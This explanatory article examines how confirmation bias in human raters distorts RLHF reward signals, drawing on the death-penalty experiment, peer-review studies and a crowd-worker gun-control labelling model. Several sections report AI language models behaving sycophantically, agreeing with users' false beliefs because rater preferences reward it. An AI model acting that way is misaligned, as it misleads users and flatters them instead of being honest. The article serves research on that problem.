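# Confirmation bias in human evaluators and the reward signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback

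## Confirmation bias, and how human ratings become a reward

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret, favour or recall information in ways that support what one already believes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgments of which response is better. Confirmation bias can affect these judgments when the person judging already has a view on the subject.

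Suppose someone asks a chatbot for exercises to wake up the ninety percent of the brain that people supposedly never use. One response accepts the premise and offers five exercises. The other explains that the premise is a myth because scans show activity across the whole brain, then suggests some ways to improve memory. A rater (a person whose judgment of responses is used in training or evaluation) must pick the better response, but has believed the myth since school. If the rater picks the exercises, the training data will include a comparison that favors the false response over the accurate one, with no record of the reason.

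Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) built pairs much like this one for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. A model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user's stated or implied view that it should correct or qualify. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They paired each response that corrected the user and explained the error with one that argued persuasively for the misconception. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. These workers were not the users who held the misconception, so the experiment measured whether independent people can tell a convincing falsehood from the truth. The brain example also involves the rater's own belief.

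### What the term covers

Some psychologists use "confirmation bias" only for the one-sided gathering of evidence. A rating task would hardly fit that definition, because the rater receives both responses. Most work on raters needs the broader definition, which also covers how people interpret evidence and what they remember of it.

A rating task most readily triggers biased interpretation, which requires only the pair of responses on the screen. A rater who believes the myth may want a source for the claim about brain scans but not for the exercises. Psychologists have documented this kind of double standard on topics such as the death penalty. Biased recall occurs when the rater checks a claim from memory and remembers the film and the schoolteacher that repeated the myth, but not the evidence against it. Biased search matters only where raters may look things up. A rater who searches for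 "how to use the other ninety percent" gets different pages from one who searches for "ten percent brain myth".

A wrong choice does not by itself prove bias. A rater who believes the myth, and whose instructions ask for the more accurate answer, may mark the exercises as more accurate in good faith. The rater is biased in the strict sense when the correction offers good evidence and they give it less weight than they would give equally good evidence for the other side. Both cases produce the same label, so they look identical in the training data. The difference probably matters to anyone trying to fix the labels, because a fact sheet may help a rater who is misinformed but do little for one who discounts the fact sheet too.

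Three tendencies related to confirmation bias can also produce bad labels. One is motivated reasoning, which starts from a conclusion the person wants to reach. A smoker comparing two answers about tobacco has a personal stake in which one is right. Confirmation bias doesn't require such a stake, so someone who believes that most of the brain goes unused may favour evidence for that belief even if they have nothing to gain from it. The two biases often occur together, since favouring supportive evidence is one way to protect a conclusion the person wants to reach.

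Automation bias is over-trust in machines. It leads people to favour whatever the machine produced, whether or not they already believed it. This gives a rater little reason to prefer either of two responses when both come from a model, but it is a serious concern when the rater sees a single answer and has to approve or reject it. The literature does not always use separate terms for the biases that arise in this second case. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, uses the label "anchoring/confirmation bias" for annotators who see a text in isolation, fail to consider better alternatives and wrongly label it high-quality. These annotators are confirming the text in front of them, which need not match any prior belief. The survey suggests having people rank several diverse outputs as a remedy.

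Unlike all of these, random error can be reduced by adding raters. If each of five raters independently picks the worse response 30% of the time, the majority picks the better one about 84% of the time, and larger panels do better. But if 60% of the available raters hold the misconception and vote accordingly, a panel of five reaches the wrong verdict 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. *Bridging the Gap* makes the same distinction between variance, where annotators disagree, and bias, where they may all agree and all be mistaken. High agreement among raters is therefore weak evidence that their labels are correct.

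### How comparisons become a reward

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes the standard recipe from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI introduced in 2022. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning. After its initial training, a language model only continues text, and may answer a question with more questions. Developers then train it on prompts paired with good answers, roughly ten thousand pairs in the early recipe, until it reliably replies as an assistant would.

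Next, the model produces two or more responses to the same prompt, and a rater records which is better. Developers collect comparisons largely because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, and Lambert points out that both may be wrong. In Anthropic's early work, raters also marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the training used only which response they preferred.

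Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small added layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

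If two responses have equal rewards, there is a 50% chance that raters prefer the first to the second. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change these chances, so the scores have no natural zero.

Fitting the reward model means reducing a penalty, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the rater chose. Suppose the rater chose the exercises, but the model currently scores the correction of the brain myth one point higher. The model then gave the rater's choice a probability of only 27%, and the penalty is 1.31. If the two scores were swapped, the penalty would be 0.31. Training therefore raises the score of the exercises and lowers that of the correction. Truth affects the calculation only to the extent that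 raters reward it.

In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. InstructGPT's training used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this stage. Raters do not judge the responses in this stage, so the scores depend on whatever pattern the reward model learned from the earlier comparisons.

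Because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, a policy that chases its scores too hard can end up with responses that score well and that people dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the policy maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

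where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. A larger β means stronger optimisation pressure: more reward-seeking and less loyalty to the starting point. (Readers who go on to Lambert should know that he uses β for the weight of the penalty itself, so that a large β there means the opposite.)

The raters' choices also influence the outcome in two variants of this recipe. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, draws N responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

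RLHF is also now only part of the training a model receives after pretraining. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly take the reward from automatic checks, and some of these, such as proof checkers, are not subject to confirmation bias. Lambert describes preference training as mainly for style and for qualities that are hard to specify. AI systems now supply many of the comparisons too, although he reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that the mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is unknown.

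### Agreeing with oneself and agreeing with the user

A rater who prefers the exercises to the correction may be favouring the response that matches their own belief. This is self-agreement, or confirmation bias in the strict sense. The rater may instead be favouring the response that matches the belief expressed in the prompt, whoever wrote it, which is user-agreement. Shapira and colleagues name both as possible sources of a preference for agreement. A rater may share the user's misconception, or may know better and still like the response that feels more supportive or saves the user's face.

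Favoring agreement with the user need not be a bias. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, note that HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, asked crowd workers to pick the more helpful response as if they had written the requests themselves. A conscientious worker playing the part of someone who believes the myth might well choose the exercises. *Bridging the Gap* warns that underspecified instructions can lead unbiased annotators to judge a slightly different task from the one intended, which then looks like systematic bias. Agreement is also often correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count it as sycophantic only where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance, so agreeing with valid claims and respecting genuine preferences do not count.

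The two tendencies come apart only when the rater and the prompt disagree, or when the prompt takes no side.

| The prompt | The rater believes | Self-agreement favours | User-agreement favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the myth | The myth | The response that agrees | The response that agrees |
| States the myth | The truth | The response that corrects | The response that agrees |
| States the truth | The myth | The response that disputes it | The response that agrees |
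| Takes no side | The myth | The response that repeats the myth | Neither |

If every case in a dataset falls in the first row, the data cannot show which tendency is at work. This is roughly what happens under author-coupled labelling, where the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. If people write what they believe, the belief in the prompt is also the rater's belief, so no cases fall in the informative rows. Much feedback from ordinary use is collected this way. ChatGPT has at times shown users two responses to their own question and asked which they prefer, and visitors to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site for comparing models, vote on answers to prompts they typed themselves.

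What a reward model can learn also depends on whether people rate responses to their own prompts. Suppose 60% of people believe X, 40% believe the opposite, and everyone picks the response that agrees with them 90% of the time. If independent raters judge the responses, the X response wins 58% of comparisons whatever the prompt says. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives X a reward advantage of about 0.3, so the reward slightly favours the majority's opinion even when the user has stated the opposite view. If people instead judge responses to their own prompts, the response that agrees with the user wins 90% of the time on both sides. Agreement then has a reward advantage of about 2.2, which is a strong incentive to mirror the user.

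Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that rewards and policies become more sycophantic when prompt writers label the responses themselves than when independent labellers do. Lambert observes that using a separate labeller makes conversations of several turns impractical, because the exchange has to continue in real time. He credits the researcher John Schulman with inspiring the question of whether prompt writers should label at all.

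### Three steps from belief to behaviour

To show that a rater's belief affects a model's behaviour, researchers need separate evidence that the belief changes the rater's labels, that those labels change the reward, and that the reward changes the behaviour.

To test whether raters' beliefs affect their labels, researchers need to know what the raters believed, independently of what the prompt said, and then check whether their choices match those beliefs. A mismatch can have encouraging causes. Clear instructions may lead raters to set their opinions aside, or a good correction may persuade them.

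Random rating errors shrink the differences between rewards without reversing them, and independent raters with opposite beliefs can offset one another. The main quantity to measure is the reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting responses on prompts that state a false belief. A positive gap can arise even without biased raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may be right to reward agreement, but a model may still learn a broader association between agreement and reward that could carry over to false claims.

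Whether a reward that favours sycophancy produces a sycophantic model depends on how strongly training optimises for that reward and on what the starting model already tends to write. Shapira and colleagues have worked out the conditions mathematically. A model's sycophancy is not enough to show that the reward caused it. When Sharma and colleagues tracked Claude 2, an Anthropic model, through reinforcement learning, they found that it was already sycophantic at the start and concluded that earlier training had probably contributed as well.

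## The death-penalty experiment and later tests of biased judgment

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two invented studies of whether it deters murder. Each side thought better of the study that agreed with its view. Because the researchers knew the participants' views in advance, they could directly test how those views affected their judgment of the evidence.

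Lord, Ross and Lepper drew two conclusions from the death-penalty experiment: people judge evidence more favorably when it agrees with them, and mixed evidence therefore makes people with opposing views disagree more. The first conclusion is the one that matters for RLHF, because RLHF records which response a rater preferred but not what the rater believed afterward. It is also the one that later researchers have reproduced.

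### What the students read and how they scored it

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reran the experiment online and set out the original procedure and scores next to their own. Lord and his colleagues had first surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates in class about their attitude to the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred murder, and whether they thought the research supported their view. They chose 48 students whose three answers were strong and consistent, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. This left out about two thirds of those surveyed, including anyone with mild or inconsistent views, so the results describe people with firm positions.

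Each student read about one study with evidence that the death penalty deters murder and another with evidence that it does not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted capital punishment, and the other compared the rates in neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which design went with which result, so a general preference for one of the designs couldn't explain the outcome.

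The students first saw a card with only the result of a study, and reported on a scale from −8 to 8 how much it had changed their views. A second card described the study's method and criticisms of it. In the version that Guess and Coppock used, critics of the neighbouring-states study object that ten other states might have given the opposite result, and the investigators reply that they have since tried other states and got similar results. The students then rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, explained their answers in writing, and again reported any change in their views. They then repeated these steps with the other study.

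| Average rating, from −8 to 8 | Supporters, 1979 | Supporters, rerun | Opponents, 1979 | Opponents, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well done: study for deterrence | 1.5 | 4.02 | −2.1 | −0.56 |
| How well done: study against deterrence | −1.6 | 0.78 | −0.3 | 2.25 |
| How convincing: study for deterrence | 1.4 | 4.00 | −2.1 | −1.54 |
| How convincing: study against deterrence | −1.8 | −0.10 | 0.1 | 0.68 |

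In the 1979 experiment, supporters of the death penalty rated the study that supported their view 3.1 points higher than the opposing study for how well it was done. Opponents rated the study that supported their view 1.8 points higher than the other, though they gave even that one a slightly negative score.

A rater does something similar when comparing two responses that reach opposite conclusions. If the researchers had asked for a single choice instead of scores, most supporters of the death penalty would presumably have chosen the study that found a deterrent effect.

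This may have happened because the details of the studies gave the students reasons to dismiss results they didn't like. After seeing only the results, opponents said the study for deterrence had moved them 0.4 points towards the death penalty, and supporters said the study against it had moved them 0.7 points away. Once they had read the methods and criticisms, opponents said the study for deterrence had left them 0.9 points more opposed, and supporters said the study against it had left them 0.7 points more in favour.

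In two experiments, Edwards and Smith (1996, *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, put more effort into refuting them, and judged them weaker. If raters do the same, a correction with a careful explanation and several sources may be at least as likely to get a low rating as a short one, because it gives a doubtful rater more to object to.

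### The ratings replicate, but the polarisation mostly does not

Guess and Coppock's rerun included 118 people who read one study on each side, with the original format and question wordings. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that supported their view 3.2 points higher than the other for how well it was done, and opponents rated the one that supported theirs 2.8 points higher. These gaps are about as large as those among Stanford students in the 1970s.

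Other researchers have found the same pattern with different materials. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people assessed essays on two controversial issues. The effect doesn't seem to require a political issue. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's result before reading the report. Those who predicted correctly rated the study's methodology more highly.

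The claim about polarisation rested on the students' own reports of how their opinions had changed. By the end, supporters of the death penalty reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. People in the rerun reported even larger shifts. But people may misjudge how much their opinions have changed. Researchers can instead measure opinions before and after, and Guess and Coppock say that no replication that did this has found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarisation, where a moderate view becomes extreme, occurs but is infrequent.

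Guess and Coppock mainly criticize the original experiment for having no comparison group. Everyone read the same mixture of reports, so the researchers could not tell how either study affected opinions. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned participants (686 of them, by the corrected count in their *Errata*) to different pairs of reports, such as two for deterrence, two against, or one of each. Those who read two reports for deterrence believed in it more than those who read two against, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and the difference was nearly the same among supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty also moved in the direction of the evidence, but less, by an estimated 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents.

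They ran similar experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. Across all three topics, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information, although only 11 were statistically significant. These are averages, so a few individuals may still have hardened their views. More hostile settings may also produce different results. Kim found in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* that partisans were open to unwelcome evidence when nothing in the material provoked them.

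People can therefore rate a piece of evidence poorly and still let it change their minds, a point Guess and Coppock credit to a 1999 article by Alan Gerber and Donald Green. This is encouraging for public debate but less so for RLHF, because only the rating goes into the training data. A rater might become somewhat less sure of the brain myth after reading a correction, yet still mark the correction as the worse response.

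### Reviewers and scientists

Students have little practice in judging research. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested people who judged research as part of their job. He sent a short manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, a journal that championed behaviourist psychology, and 67 returned a review.

The manuscript dealt with a then-current dispute over whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists mostly denied that it does. All the reviewers received the same introduction and description of the method. The results supported the behaviourist view in one version, but in another Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves in the graph so that the same data counted against it.

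On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers gave the method an average of 4.2 when the results suited them and 2.4 when they didn't. They typically recommended accepting the version with welcome results after moderate revisions, and rejecting the other or requiring major changes. Their ratings of the topic's relevance hardly differed. A group that saw no results gave the method 3.4, between the other two, but the groups were too small to show whether the welcome results raised the score, the unwelcome ones lowered it, or both.

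Mahoney had also accidentally left a mistake in the manuscript. The method section said that the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Three of the twelve reviewers who read welcome results pointed this out, compared with ten of the fourteen who read unwelcome results. The mistake was equally visible in both versions, so raters may not look for errors in a response they agree with.

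The reviewers also agreed with one another far less than they expected. They predicted an agreement of 0.69 on the method, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the actual figure was 0.03. Among those who saw clear results, reviewers' ratings of the method had a correlation of 0.94 with their final recommendations. Developers sometimes ask raters to score accuracy separately from other qualities, but a correlation this high suggests that the separate scores may still reflect one overall impression.

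Mahoney inferred the reviewers' beliefs from the journal they worked for instead of asking them, and each group had only a dozen or so people. Reviewers may also prefer some kinds of result whatever their theory. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a paper. They gave the methods higher scores when the paper reported a positive finding, and found more errors when it reported no difference. That preference doesn't easily explain the gap in Mahoney's experiment, where the unwelcome version also reported a clear effect. But his reviewers judged the method about as harshly when the results were ambiguous as when they were unwelcome, so they seem to have disliked unclear results too.

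For *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) ran a laboratory experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences and then surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversial issue. Both groups rated research reports higher in quality when the reports agreed with their existing beliefs. Among the students, the size of the effect depended on how strongly they held those beliefs.

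Hiring experts as raters is therefore unlikely to remove the tendency. It may still improve the labels, since experts' beliefs about their own field are more often correct.

### How large the effect is

The effect in the death-penalty experiment was larger than is typical. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, combined 51 experiments with a total of 18,815 American participants. They included only experiments in which people judged closely matched material that either suited their politics or did not, such as the same study with opposite results or the same policy endorsed by different parties.

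The average correlation between whether the material suited people and how favourably they judged it was 0.245. For the 1979 experiment alone it was 0.643, the second largest of the 51. The true effect seems to vary widely between settings, from almost zero to nearly 0.5. Published studies showed larger effects (0.266) than unpublished ones (0.139), although a separate statistical check found no sign of missing studies.

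If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, the average correlation of 0.245 puts the centres of the curves about half a standard deviation apart. A randomly chosen rating of agreeable material would then be higher than a randomly chosen rating of disagreeable material about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased group. Under the Bradley–Terry model, winning 64% of comparisons corresponds to a reward advantage of roughly 0.6. This is only a guide to the scale, because the participants were not choosing between AI responses. Still, a bias that psychologists would call modest would easily be large enough for a reward model to learn.

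Liberals and conservatives showed almost the same average bias, at 0.235 and 0.255. Baron and Jost (2019) argue in *False Equivalence* that the conclusion that both groups are similarly biased doesn't follow from the studies, and Ditto's group defended the conclusion in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019). This dispute may matter less for preference data than it seems, because equal and opposite biases cancel only if the two camps are equally common among the raters. Many false beliefs, such as the brain myth, also have no rival camp whose errors could offset them.

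### When it is reasonable to doubt a surprising study

Baron and Jost also objected, more basically, that these experiments may measure rational updating rather than bias. A sensible person with good reason to believe something will suspect a flaw more readily in a study that contradicts the belief than in one that supports it. Physicists who hear of a particle travelling faster than light, for example, will first check the equipment for faults.

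Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, shows how this works. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder and, before seeing a study's result, thinks the study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a worthless one is right half the time.

If the study is sound, the reader expects a result for deterrence with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a result against it with probability 0.18. If the study is worthless, each result has a probability of 0.5. After seeing the result, the reader should therefore conclude:

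P(sound, given a result for deterrence) = 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5) = 62%

P(sound, given a result against deterrence) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5) = 26%

The reader rates the study that matches their belief as far more likely to be sound, without any political motive or error in logic. Someone who is 90% sure that the death penalty has no deterrent effect would reach the opposite ratings by the same reasoning.

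The unwelcome study lowers this reader's confidence in deterrence from 90% to 79%, even though the reader thinks the study is probably worthless. A second study with the opposite result brings it back to 90%. So a perfectly rational reader would rate the two studies very differently, respond to each of them, and end up no more extreme than before. This is roughly the pattern that has survived replication. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even polarisation can come from an unbiased evaluation of evidence.

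Ditto and colleagues accept that explanations of this kind are very hard to rule out. They tried to make such explanations less plausible by excluding experiments that measured only people's general attitudes and keeping those where people judged the material itself. This helps because a study's result is little evidence about the quality of its method once the reader can see the method in full. But readers never see everything. A reviewer can't tell from a manuscript whether the data are genuine, and an implausible result is a fair reason to question them.

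More recent experiments suggest that reasonable doubt is only part of the explanation. McKenna and Dunning (2024) gave people numerical data from studies of gun-control measures. In two of their three experiments, people reached the correct conclusion more often when the data fitted their political preferences. Reasonable doubt doesn't easily explain this difference, because doubting a study's soundness shouldn't change how people read its numbers.

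Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, compared people who judged a study's quality before learning its result with people who already knew the result. The first group couldn't have favoured a conclusion they hadn't seen, so their ratings served as an impartial benchmark. Across four studies with 4,010 participants, the ratings of partisans who knew the result departed from this benchmark, and their prior beliefs and their preferences about what was true each contributed independently. The Bayesian argument can excuse the influence of prior beliefs, at least well-founded ones, but not the influence of preferences, because wanting something to be true is not evidence for it.

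### Reasonable raters can still produce misleading labels

In RLHF, a rater's choice reflects both the evidence in the responses and the rater's prior beliefs, and the reward model cannot separate the two. This would be a problem even if raters were shown to reason well.

Suppose the raters are all 90% sure of the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, which means odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. The response correcting the myth describes brain scans that would be four times as likely if the myth were false. A rater who follows Bayes' rule divides the odds by four, which leaves 9 to 4, or a confidence of 69%. The rater has updated by the right amount but still thinks the response agreeing with the myth is more likely to be accurate.

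If raters choose the agreeing response as often as they believe it to be accurate, it wins 69% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model its reward advantage is the logarithm of the odds, which splits neatly into two parts:

ln(9/4) = ln 9 − ln 4 = 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81

The 2.20 comes from the raters' prior belief, and the −1.39 from the evidence they were shown. Raters with no prior opinion would have favored the correction by 1.39. The reward model receives only the total, 0.81, so it learns to score the myth above the correction. More raters with the same belief would only make that estimate more precise.

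Removing raters' prior beliefs altogether would be a mistake, because those beliefs include the knowledge that developers are paying for. A doctor who rejects a fluent answer because it gives far too high a drug dose is relying on a prior belief, and that belief improves the label. Prior beliefs cause trouble when many raters share a false one. A developer can't tell from the rating of a single response whether the belief behind it is true, and so needs some outside check on the facts.

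### Asking people to consider the opposite

As a remedy, Mahoney suggested that journals have reviewers judge a study's relevance and method before they see its results. This is hard to do with AI responses. A response that corrects the brain myth states its conclusion in the first sentence, and a rater can hardly judge its accuracy without knowing what it claims.

A different approach is to change how people read. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, started from the idea that people are biased partly because they don't think of possibilities that conflict with their current belief. They ran two experiments, one on how people assess new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, they prompted participants to consider the opposite, either directly or through materials that made the opposite possibility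 more noticeable, and compared this with telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did. That instruction made it more obvious what the researchers hoped to see, so if participants had merely been trying to please them, it should have worked at least as well. It was probably less effective because people who hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard already think they are being fair, so the instruction gives them nothing new to do.

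Rating guidelines that ask only for objectivity may fail for the same reason. A more specific guideline could ask raters whether they would have accepted the same sources and reasoning had they led to the other conclusion. The 1984 study did not test this on paid raters, who work quickly through hundreds of items. Even if it worked for them, it would correct only the double standard. The raters in the brain example apply no double standard, and they would keep choosing the myth until someone gave them stronger evidence against it.

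## Crowd workers labelling statements about gun control

Much of the human-labelled data used to train AI systems comes from crowd workers, who do short tasks for small payments on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. In *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Gemalmaz and Yin (2021) asked 110 American Mechanical Turk workers to label 12 statements about gun control as fact or opinion. They then checked whether the workers made mistakes that favoured their own political side.

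The instructions told workers to label each statement as factual or opinion regardless of whether they thought it was accurate or agreed with it. Reasonable doubt could have justified participants' judgements in the death-penalty experiment, but it can't justify biased labels here, because believing a claim is no reason to label it a fact rather than an opinion.

The researchers took the factual statements from Wikipedia and reworded them to remove giveaways such as statistics. For the opinions, they picked arguments from a debating website that broke Wikipedia's rules on neutral writing. Another 47 workers judged whether a liberal or a conservative would be more likely to use each statement. "Gun bans alleviate intimate partner homicide" counted as a liberal fact, and "Most of the problematic shooting events were led by mentally ill people" as a conservative opinion. The second seems like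 a claim that could be checked against crime records, so a few of the answers counted as mistakes may be fair readings of the instructions.

### Measuring the bias

A worker could make four kinds of mistake, and Gemalmaz and Yin combined the rates of all four into one score:

bias = (conservative facts called opinions) + (liberal opinions called facts) − (liberal facts called opinions) − (conservative opinions called facts)

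The researchers measured each rate in standard deviations above or below the average worker. A positive score means that the worker's mistakes favoured the liberal side. A careless worker who made all four mistakes equally often would score near zero if other workers did the same. But because the score compares workers with one another, it can't detect a bias that all of them share. If every worker called the conservative opinions facts, that mistake would add nothing to anyone's score.

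Across all 12 statements, the 57 liberals averaged 0.18 and the 42 conservatives averaged −0.12, a difference in the expected direction. The 11 neutral workers averaged −0.47, which is further to the conservative side than the conservatives' average. The correlation between conservatism and the score was −0.086 (p = 0.37). If politics made no difference, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 37% of the time.

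The correlation was stronger on the statements that workers most often got wrong. It was −0.19 for the hardest statement, −0.24 for the hardest two, −0.26 for the hardest three, −0.18 for the hardest four and −0.22 for the hardest five. All except the correlation for the hardest four were significant at the 0.05 level.

Looking at the hard statements makes sense because when nearly everyone labels a statement correctly, there are few mistakes for politics to influence. But the subsets overlap, so the five results are not independent, and the first depends on a single statement. Dividing the significance threshold by five, a strict correction for making five comparisons, would leave only the result for the hardest three statements significant. Even there, politics accounts for about 6% of the variation in the score. The hardest statements may also be the ones whose official labels are most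 open to dispute.

So the experiment is weak evidence that these workers were biased in general, but it supports the narrower hypothesis that politics influences labels mainly when the right answer is unclear. Researchers could test this on new statements by choosing the subset in advance. If the hypothesis is right, checking raters on easy items would miss most of the bias.

### When more votes make the error more certain

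Companies commonly deal with unreliable labels by collecting several for each item. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations* (2026) says many firms rely on large pools of annotators, majority votes, and occasional test items with known answers. People usually justify voting with the Condorcet jury theorem. *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets* explains that larger groups do better if their members are more likely to be right than wrong. That condition can fail when many members share a misconception, as with the brain myth.

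Gemalmaz and Yin's model of how workers label statements can show when this happens. It gives the chance that a worker picks the "preferable" label, which here is "factual" but could be "true" in a task about fake news:

P(factual) = e^(−a[(1 − p)(s − c)² + pz])

- s is the statement's political position, from 0 (extremely liberal) to 1 (extremely conservative).
- c is the worker's position on the same scale.
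- z is the correct answer: 0 for a factual statement, 1 for an opinion.
- p is how much the worker goes by the correct answer rather than by agreement. At 1 the worker's own views have no influence, and at 0 nothing else does.
- a is how reluctant workers in general are to call anything factual. At 0 they call everything factual.

In the model, a worker is less likely to label a statement "factual" if it is far from the worker's views or if it really is an opinion. The value of p sets the relative weight of the two.

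Take a conservative opinion (s = 0.9, z = 1) and workers who are heavily influenced by their own views (p = 0.2), with a = 2. For a like-minded worker at c = 0.9, the distance is zero:

P(factual) = e^(−2 × 0.2) = 67%

For an opposed worker at c = 0.1, the squared distance is 0.64:

P(factual) = e^(−2 × (0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2)) = 24%

If 70% of the pool is like-minded and the rest opposed, a randomly chosen worker calls the opinion a fact 54% of the time. In an evenly divided pool the figure is 46%. The difference looks small, but voting magnifies it:

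| Votes on the statement | Majority is wrong, 70% like-minded pool | Majority is wrong, even pool |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 42% |
| 101 | 80% | 18% |
| 1,001 | Over 99% | Under 1% |

With these numbers, the average vote is more likely to be wrong than right once more than about 60% of the workers are like-minded. Beyond that point, paying for more votes makes the wrong label more certain, even though the like-minded workers still get the statement right a third of the time.

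The same pool, which is 70% conservative, labels liberal opinions much more accurately. Only 37% of its workers call a liberal opinion at s = 0.1 factual, so a large enough vote will correctly label it an opinion. The finished dataset then labels conservative opinions as facts and liberal ones as opinions. Someone who checked only the liberal statements would conclude that the workers were labelling accurately.

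### Inferring workers' views from their labels

Gemalmaz and Yin's remedy was to estimate each worker's leaning and take it into account. Their algorithm needs only the labels, not workers' reported politics or information about which statements are conservative.

The algorithm, called expectation-maximisation, starts with initial guesses for all the unknown quantities and then repeats two steps. First, it uses the current estimates for the workers and statements to calculate the probability that each statement is factual. Then it uses those probabilities to adjust the estimates so that the workers' labels become more probable under the model. It stops when the estimates settle or after 1,000 rounds.

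The result can depend on the first guesses, so the researchers ran the procedure three times. They aimed to put the workers in political order in the first run and the statements in political order in the second. They started the third run from both orderings. They kept the run that made the labels most probable.

In the example above, the algorithm would not count all votes equally, as a majority vote does. If it has placed everyone correctly, a vote for "factual" multiplies the odds that the conservative statement is factual by about 1.5, whoever casts it, but the weight of a vote for "opinion" depends on the worker. Opposed workers call conservative statements opinions most of the time (64% of the time for facts and 76% for opinions), so their vote multiplies the odds of "opinion" by only about 1.2. A like-minded worker in this model never calls a factual statement an opinion if it exactly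 matches their views, so one "opinion" vote from such a worker is enough to show that the statement is an opinion. Real workers rarely match a statement exactly, but a vote against one's own side still counts for much more than an opposed worker's vote. In the pool that is 70% like-minded, a majority vote would tend to override the third of like-minded workers who gave the right answer, whereas the algorithm would give their votes the most weight.

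On the gun-control labels, the algorithm was almost always more accurate than majority voting and six more elaborate methods, some of which weight workers by their skill. The researchers tested it on random samples of 20, 50 and 80 workers and on all 110, and its lead grew with the number of workers. But there were only 12 statements, so getting one more right raises accuracy by 8 percentage points, and the lead may depend on very few statements.

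They also simulated 25 workers labelling 100 statements. The algorithm had its largest advantage when the workers' views were widely spread or polarised. When most workers leaned towards one extreme, or most were near the middle, it did no better than the best existing methods. The test favoured the algorithm, because the simulated labels came from the formula it assumes. Even so, a majority vote could be the best method when workers were very reluctant to call anything factual and their views were balanced.

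The advantage disappears because the algorithm has no differing views to compare when the workers are similar. Suppose that everyone is at 0.9 and that 67% of them call some statement factual. The statement could be the conservative opinion from the example or a factual statement at 0.4, since the formula also gives 67% for a fact at that distance from the workers' views. Adding more workers at 0.9 wouldn't help distinguish the two, but adding workers at 0.1 would, because they would call the fact factual 87% of the time and the opinion only 24%.

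So the method helps least when nearly all raters share the mistaken belief, which is also when majority voting fails worst. If hardly any raters doubt the brain myth, the labels may contain too little disagreement to reveal the error. Test items with known answers could supply the missing information, but only if some of them test mistaken beliefs that the raters share.

### Neutral wording and political truth

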